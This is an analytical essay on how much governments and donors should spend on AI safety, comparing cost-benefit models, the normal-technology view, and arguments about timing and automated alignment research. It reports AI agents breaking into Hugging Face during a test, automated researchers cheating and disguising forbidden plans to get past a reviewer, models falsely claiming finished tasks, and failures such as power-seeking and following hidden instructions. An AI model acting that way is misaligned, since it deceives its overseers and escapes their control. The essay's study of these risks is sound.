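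The rough estimate has the same problem. It is really 1.8 percent of one year's consumption, spread over the whole period, or about $1,000 per American. Over ten years, that is $100 per person a year, or about $33 billion a year nationally, which is still a very large programme. In his slides, Jones described about $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, as straightforward to justify.

### When the best budget is zero

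Jones himself asked when society should spend nothing on reducing the risk. He multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar does more good as consumption.

At the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones concluded that society should spend a lot. The product would fall below 1 if the money were a fifth as effective or if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. With matching units, the number of years drops out of the test and the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the corrected budget is zero even at the baseline.

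Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best budget was zero in 13 percent of the runs.

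These averages have the same mismatch of units, and correcting it would make the best budget zero in most of the main runs. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, repeated the original figures and put 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now". Jones may well be right, but his claim needs better support than this average.

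In the random draws, Jones also treated every value within a range as equally likely. This favours spending, because it leaves only about a one-in-ten chance that spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than a tenth of the removable risk. Someone who has no idea whether safety research works at all could reasonably think such a small effect much more likely. The main simulations also exclude any risk above 2 percent, which works against spending, since the median researcher in the survey put the risk at 5 percent or more.

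### Covid, and a risk that stays put

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones for taking on an important question with so little data. But he pointed out that Covid clearly caused individual deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggested climate change as another comparison, and noted that the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on mitigating and preventing it.

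Jones concedes that the pandemic was fairly short and that nobody has shown that 4 percent of GDP was the right amount. People who stayed at home during the pandemic were mostly protecting themselves and those around them, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets almost none of the benefit personally. The pandemic shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death, but not that they would vote for a tax to reduce a risk they can't see.

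Lashkari also questioned whether society can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development. Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway, and that the danger arrives on a fixed date unless spending removes it. But most of the measures that Bengio and colleagues proposed would affect how companies develop AI. According to Lashkari, investment in AI was then about 1 percent of US GDP. If Jones's model implies spending many times that much on safety, building AI more slowly might well be cheaper.

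A slowdown would also postpone the benefits of AI, so the same way of valuing lives can favour speed. In earlier work summarised in his slides, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for 10 percent economic growth a year. He found that people who are not very averse to risk should accept 33 percent. The figure was 2 percent or less for people who would value extra consumption much less once they were rich. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, even these more cautious people should accept 25 percent, because it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them.

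Growiec and Prettner were far more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They found that even if AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, society should build it only if the immediate risk of extinction was below 0.28 percent. They also calculated that if nobody can stop AI, society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year to avoid even a very low risk. That is an estimate of what avoiding the risk would be worth, and doesn't show that any research programme could achieve it. The gap between 25 percent and 0.28 percent shows how much the result depends on assumptions about AI's benefits and people's attitude to risk.

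### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, based on a list of things a government could buy. They consider the danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war), they get a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. On that estimate, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

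They assume that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Then they calculate the benefit in steps:

1. With 330 million Americans, each with at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying if a catastrophe happens, the package saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
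3. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the test, and about 80 percent of the benefit would go to people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the package's effect. With that figure, a higher value of life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

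Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. This is a small part of the total, most of which would pay for protection against pandemics. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it has about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. That is easier to believe than the assumptions needed to justify a budget of 15.8 percent of GDP. But it is still a judgement, because they do not show that the money would have even this effect.

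Shulman and Thornley are also much more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce the combined risk by more than 20 times as much, even on their cautious estimate. They have specific projects in mind, such as better laboratory safety and monitoring waste water for new germs, and expect the best of these to reduce risk much more per dollar than the rest. Jones's formula has no such bargains, because it assumes each dollar is only slightly less effective than the one before. The case for investment therefore depends at least as much on whether there are still cheap, effective AI safety projects to fund as on the exact size of the risk.

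The result of this test also depends on the speed of progress. Shulman and Thornley spread the century's risk evenly over its decades, but acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than ten years away. If the benefits came after 30 years instead of ten, the $1.27 trillion would be worth only about $167 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate, and the package would fail the test. On their preferred assumptions, the package would still be worth about 11 times its cost. The case therefore holds at any speed under their main estimates, but not if one takes the most cautious figure at every step.

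### Why they leave out future generations

Many supporters of this position would argue that the deaths of people alive today are the smaller part of the loss from extinction, which would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, perhaps an enormous number. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often conclude that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else.

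Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to base government policy on the claim that losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. That claim implies that a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in the risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies. Most voters would reject this, so a democratic government couldn't sustain it.

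They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because safety measures often make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is then 1 percent. Suppose also that safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning system halves the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only another 0.25.

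Shulman and Thornley base their case on people's own interest in staying alive. This makes it acceptable to far more people, but it also removes the main reason for thinking that spending should be almost unlimited.

### If nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has one worth using. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because there have been many accidents, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. There is also no reliable theory to calculate from. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts, which is another difference between AI and Russell's example.

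That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, was 0.38 percent. A good record does not show who is right, because detecting that someone systematically exaggerates very rare dangers could take a hundred million forecasts or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it or to forecast it. Lashkari listed overconfidence and the wording of questions among the reasons to distrust surveys of AI researchers.

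If the superforecasters are right, very large budgets are not justified. Spread evenly until 2100, the risk they estimate is about 0.05 percent per decade. In Jones's published model, the best budget is already zero at a risk of 0.1 percent, and the corrected version requires a far higher risk, 2.4 percent. But on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a smaller budget of $10 billion over ten years would be worth spending if it removed about 3 percent of the risk the superforecasters estimate for that decade.

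An unknowable risk is different from a low one, because a government that spends nothing is also assuming a probability. Lashkari mentioned that a government can decide without a single estimate by choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad across all the plausible probabilities. This favours spending more, but it gives great influence to whoever proposes the highest probability that others still consider plausible.

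Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that governments cannot legitimately limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a policy needs more justification when its burdens are large and fall more heavily on some groups than others. Their example is restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. The objection applies just as well to a tax that takes a tenth of national income. It has much less force against a research grant, which costs each taxpayer very little and does not forbid anything.

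## The case for funding responses to present harms and general resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, but they want governments to spend money on AI. They set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform the economy, but over decades, and people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws.

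Some proponents of this approach accept that AI methods have advanced rapidly. But they don't think this speed directly changes AI's effects much, because they believe the benefits and risks come mainly from its use.

### From a model to a changed workplace

Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the steps with programming. Researchers invent language models. A company then builds one into a code editor, a product people can use. Some people start making simple apps with it. Eventually people's habits adapt, and perhaps everyone has software tailored to their needs.

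Invention can be sudden, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later steps to be slow for reasons that would remain even with better models. When mistakes could do serious harm, an application has to improve through real-world use, and safety concerns limit how fast that use can expand. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better technology let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades.

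Organisations also change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they organised work and whom they hired.

A budget based on this reasoning would not rise and fall with each new model. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said their new supporters might have misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough the next day shouldn't have counted against their view.

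### What they would pay for

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want society to build resilience before a shock arrives. They prefer this to nonproliferation, their term for measures that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models. They expect such limits to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and to leave more of society dependent on a few models. A flaw in one model could then affect everybody, much as computer worms spread among machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

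They also want governments to pay for reducing uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, "speculative" in the same sense, because research might show that the true risk is zero. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk he was glad that people were studying existential threats.

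Across their essays, they would fund or support:

- research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, about which people know strikingly little
- early-warning systems, reporting of failures, and technical experts in government who can act on the reports
- AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in their software
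- better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI
- workforce training, stronger safety nets, and journalism and the arts, the last two with money from taxes on AI companies

### Harm that needs no forecast

The case for dealing with present harms would hold even if AI progress slowed. People can accept it without accepting the argument about slow diffusion, and vice versa. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or the displacement of workers, which address harms that exist now.

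Some of these harms come from AI that works badly. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the internal tests it relied on diagnoses that people had already made.

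Discrimination can come from techniques that are hardly advancing. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. If such a method gives one group of defendants unfairly high risk scores, it would do so with or without language models.

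Fraud may become easier as models improve. A criminal can have a model search social media for employees of a large company and write each one a personalized email. A model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browsers and staff training than rely on models to refuse.

Other harms do not depend on an institution failing. Fake sexual images hurt the people they depict as soon as somebody shares them. Many translators and copywriters have already lost their jobs. Some chatbots flatter users so persistently that they may feed delusions, a problem most observers did not expect. Meanwhile, election manipulation with AI has not happened in the way many people predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the social effects of AI are harder to predict than its capabilities, which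 is one reason they prefer general resilience to preparation for a particular scenario.

Experts disagree about what to prepare for. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose from 24 risks the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by 23.5 percent for centralisation of power and 22.1 percent for disinformation. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. The experts' concerns also did not always match their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. This is a reason not to spend a whole budget on one danger, though the survey cannot show which dangers funding would reduce.

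Evidence that a harm exists does not show that a particular programme reduces it, but a government can find out within a year or two whether a new fraud filter has reduced losses, and stop paying for it if it has not. It would be much harder to tell whether a research programme had prevented human extinction.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that people should focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, including cyberattacks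 and child sexual exploitation material.

A writer in Undark suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm their products already do. This suspicion was reasonable when companies gave up nothing by issuing warnings. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model, although companies can still gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

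In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from present harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated AI's ability to cause different kinds of harm, or the likelihood and impact of those harms.

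The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not lower ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, and in the February experiment they raised those ratings slightly. Even after reading about existential threats, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

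One result supports the critics, but it did not appear in a larger experiment in June. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

These results are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But they measure opinions just after reading, and the critics also worry about money and political attention. A minister who is equally worried about two problems may have the budget for only one. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that the debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

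*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to support a general presumption that claims of distraction are false, though it accepts that distraction does happen. The presumption seems fair for public concern. Testing it for budgets would require looking at what funders cut when they began paying for work on extinction risk.

### Dangers that do not wait for adoption

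The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he disagreed that its risks were normal. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they never turned themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He thought the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

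Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They agreed that the slow pace at which organisations adopt technology doesn't stop an attacker from doing harm. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems and could repair the flaws the tools found.

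This reply works for dangers that defenders can search for and fix, but it does not cover accidents inside an AI company, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Before that incident, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They also thought keeping AI under control did not seem particularly hard.

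In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think known methods would have prevented the attack, but they no longer regard control as a solved problem. They want investment in better methods, in tools that make existing methods usable, and in organisational changes so that companies use them.

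These are large concessions. If one company's test can harm outsiders, slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection. Rapid progress is then a reason for urgency again, at least for work on controlling agents.

### Is resilience fast enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restricting the most capable models can delay wider access to their abilities by more than a few months, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. But that also leaves defenders little time. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability becomes public six months after a company first develops it, and a hospital needs two years to replace its vulnerable software. Even if the hospital starts work when the company develops the ability, it will be exposed for 18 months after the ability becomes public. This is a reason to start work on resilience early, but also to restrict the model temporarily. Narayanan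 and Kapoor accept that tests before release could give defenders useful time.

Cybersecurity went through a period when defence failed. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Society improved its defences afterwards. That would be impossible after extinction, so resilience works against that danger only if people build it beforehand.

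Kapoor and Narayanan expect warnings to come in time. They note that OpenAI's agents misbehaved conspicuously and were bad at hiding their traces while they were still far from doing serious damage. The incidents of 2026 fit this expectation, but they are evidence about only a few dangers, mostly in hacking, where Kapoor and Narayanan had misjudged the rate of progress.

### Where the aims overlap, and where they don't

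The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* examines AI both as a powerful tool that spreads through fallible institutions and as a path to systems that people may not be able to control. A government that doesn't know which view is right can look for spending that would help in either case.

Incident reporting is a good candidate for funding. The existing AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it omits incidents that journalists don't notice or don't consider newsworthy. A public reporting system could record frauds and harm to chatbot users as well as agents escaping their restrictions. It would have to include near misses, because an agent that escapes during a test may not have hurt anyone yet. Including them would add little to the cost.

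Independent audits for present harms and for future risks overlap less. People on both sides of the debate want audits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses fears of superintelligence but still considers independent expertise in testing powerful systems a priority. The same law could give auditors access to the systems they need for both kinds of audit. But checking a sepsis tool takes patient records and medical statisticians, while checking whether a model deceives its developers takes access to the model and people who understand its training. A government should not expect a team funded for one kind of audit to be able to do the other.

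Cyber defence probably serves both aims best, because repairing a flaw in a hospital's software protects it from both criminals and runaway agents. The two sides disagree about who should have the strongest tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that during the July attack, Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Open tools help defenders, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that releasing powerful models openly could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

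The aims do compete for research grants. Suppose a public funder has 10 million to spend and receives two good applications, each for the whole sum. One team wants to find out which job applicants are wrongly rejected by hiring software. The other wants to detect whether a model more capable than its overseers is hiding its goals. The projects need different specialists, and neither team would have much use for the other's results. To choose between them, the funder has to decide how seriously to take the risk of a future catastrophe.

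Within technical safety research, Kapoor and Narayanan think additional money is likely to achieve more if spent on control, which limits and monitors what AI agents can do, than on alignment, which tries to give them the right goals. Someone who expects AI to evade any monitoring would favor alignment.

### What it would cost

Narayanan and Kapoor call for heavy investment in resilience but don't estimate its cost. That cost depends on how many organisations need protection, so it could easily exceed the cost of research on advanced AI. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals and 13,000 public school districts. If security testing and repairs cost 100,000 dollars a year for each, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be 1.9 billion dollars a year. Shulman and Thornley allowed at most about 1 billion dollars a year for AI safety and governance together.

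Much of this spending would be worthwhile even without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long-standing argument that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and they warn against relabelling such problems as AI risks and then favouring AI-specific remedies. Jackson (2026) goes further in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presenting resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

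Other responses need less public money. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do, which would make developers pay for much of the work of preventing harm. Enforcing a law against discriminatory hiring software requires inspectors and courts, but the firms that sell or use the software pay most of the cost.

On this view, public budgets should grow mainly with the number of people and organisations exposed to harm, not with models' test scores. If twice as many people use chatbots for emotional support, the state may need to do more for vulnerable users even if the models have not improved. Cyber defence and the control of AI agents are exceptions, because new capabilities in these areas can create danger before many people use them.

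However, a lack of money may not be the main obstacle to resilience, which requires many agencies, companies and local institutions to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the US government's poor record largely on its cumbersome procedures and the number of people who can block a decision. A larger budget alone would not remove those obstacles.

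## The case against spending much more now

A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose a large increase in safety spending this year. Money saved now can be spent in a few years, when researchers may know better how to use it and may have AI systems to do much of the work. Some people also argue that caution about AI is itself harmful, because many people will die waiting for its benefits.

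### Aiming at a distant danger

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared an hour of work done now with an hour done closer to the danger. His main reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness, was that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that a different risk mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

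Savings also grow in the meantime. Ord noted that with returns of a few percent a year above inflation, money can buy twice as much labour after two or three decades.

But he also identified work that people should do early:

- Course setting means finding out which risks and approaches deserve the effort. The sooner a movement learns that it is training the wrong specialists, the fewer of them it trains.
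- Self-improvement, such as education or better management, pays off for longer if it happens sooner.
- Growth means attracting people and money that attract more in turn. Ord thought that one early hour of recruitment could lead to a hundred hours of later work.
- Some research has serial depth, which means that people have to finish each stage before they can begin the next, as with the floors of a skyscraper.

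Ord was least certain about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough.

All of this early work costs money, so his argument is mainly about what to fund first. A donor who accepted it would move money from specific research to recruitment and training, and would cut total spending only if there were too few good projects of that kind.

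The argument also depended on Ord's expectation that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. He advised people to concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, which ended in 2024, and on specific risks in the decades after that. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, only 12 years away, so the same reasoning supports much more direct research than it did in 2014.

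The closer the deadline, the more useful later work must be to justify waiting. Suppose a donor has 10 million, earns 5 percent a year on whatever she has not spent, and produces work according to the illustrative formula for finished work, with λ at 0.5. If she has 30 years, saves everything for 20 and spends it over the last ten, she finishes about a quarter less work than if she had spent equal amounts every year. Waiting is then worthwhile if the later work is at least 1.3 times as useful. If she has six years and waits for five of them, she finishes less than half as much work as she would with equal annual spending, and the later work has to be 2.3 times as useful.

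With Ord's factor of ten, waiting would be better in both cases. But he was thinking of a threat decades away, and researchers would normally learn much less in five years. Fast progress complicates this, because it shortens both the wait for better information and the time left to use it. In 2023, Amodei thought AI models were too primitive for research on their dangers to be of much use, but he changed his mind within a few years.

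In 2014, a reader replied to Ord that a movement needs something to form around. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, while people who talk about doing research attract people who like to talk about it. In January 2026, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, republished Ord's essay and asked whether the movement should have invested more in growth and less in research. One respondent thought the movement still had less talent and power than big problems require, and that resources had been drawn away from its best sources of growth several times.

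### Preparing for the less likely date

Nobody knows how long donors have before advanced AI arrives, and Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this uncertainty favours doing more research early. He asked whether an extra unit of safety work should prepare for AI that arrives within 20 years (by 2035) or in the 50 years after that.

His first model starts from the idea that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that case, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra unit of work is then worth half as much if people are going to do twice as much work altogether. The value of preparing for early AI, relative to later AI, is the product of three ratios:

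- how likely early arrival is compared with later arrival
- how relevant today's work is to early AI compared with later AI
- how much work the later problem will receive in total compared with the early one

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Using the medians, he got:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

His colleagues thought early arrival was only about a fifth as likely, but extra work on that scenario still came out about three times as valuable, mainly because so few people would have time to work on it.

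His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone adds 1 percent to all the work done so far on a problem, the total stays 1 percent higher until AI arrives, however long that takes. The calculation therefore uses the work already done on each problem instead of future work. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, so the result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. In this model, work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier AI.

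Cotton-Barratt chose these models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He leaned weakly towards more work on early-arrival scenarios, partly because people hate to look silly, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely event will usually seem to have wasted that time.

The probabilities have changed since 2015. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years would replace 0.22 with 1, and get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second. Those figures are probably too high. Many researchers have since studied language models, so it is very unlikely that people have still done three times as much work on the later problem as on the earlier one. If they have done equal amounts on both, the second model gives a tie. Even so, the argument for waiting is much weaker for work that would help if AI came soon,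 since nobody will be able to do that work later.

### Letting AI do the research

Donors who wait may be able to buy research far more cheaply. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour. The models to be corrected sometimes gave in to users' mistaken beliefs, obeyed disguised harmful requests, followed instructions hidden in documents, sought power, lied under pressure, made claims that a source didn't support, showed social bias, revealed private information, gamed the stated goal or hid uncertainty.

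For each failure, the agents worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
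5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and rejected the method if the model's general abilities had clearly declined. The agent then posted the result for the other four to see.

They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. They contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. Agents that started from a human idea did no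 better than those that chose their own.

The contest favored the agents. Each person had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents learned from every result. The agents' best score was also partly luck, because it was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and improved its safety score. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

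Running an agent is still much cheaper than paying a researcher. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours, but the $960 doesn't include the computing power for training the models.

In an early test, a somewhat weaker model also improved a stronger one, which AI would need to do to keep its successors safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so it can't show that the model was nearly as safe in other respects.

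These results are a good reason not to hire hundreds of people to do what the agents can already do, but a weaker reason to save the money. The agents needed tests to aim for, and people had written and validated those tests. The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its current, narrower title fits the evidence better. If agents make it cheap to fix whatever people can measure, then finding new failures and building tests for them become more valuable, and people can start on both now.

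### Who would notice a mistake?

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Usually an agent resubmitted the same method, which could score higher by chance, but a few tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

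Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They say safety research includes many judgements that people are bad at checking, such as whether a model that behaves honestly in tests will still do so when it could cause serious harm. Researchers can't test that directly without risking the harm.

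An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make mistakes that people do not notice. It may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that gives a file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested for deception. AI systems already misreport their work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

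Even correct studies can mislead people who combine them carelessly. Suppose a new model is dangerous, and each of ten studies has a 50 percent chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all ten would miss the danger if it were, the chance is at least 1 in 10. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

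This objection is weak for the ten failures that Chen and colleagues chose, because tests decided whether a fix had worked. It is much stronger against a plan to leave the hardest questions to AI. Anyone with such a plan should want money spent now on ways to check the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking problems that only experts can grade and testing which methods of AI assistance help non-experts grade them correctly.

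The period when AI is good enough to do difficult safety research and people can still control it may also be short. In an intelligence explosion of the kind Chan and colleagues describe, it might last only months. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) considered what donors could do if they learned that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about to arrive. (AGI usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work.) They guessed that donors would have half a year and could spend only a tenth of their money in that time. They also assumed that doubling spending in that period would produce only 3.5 percent more research, because people might panic and only a few insiders might have access to the system.

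Cheap automated researchers could make that last guess far too pessimistic, but they would still need computing power, permission to work on the most advanced models and people able to judge the results. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Those would take much longer to study than ones that appear in a 30-minute experiment, so safety could improve more slowly than capabilities even with automated researchers.

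### The cost of delay

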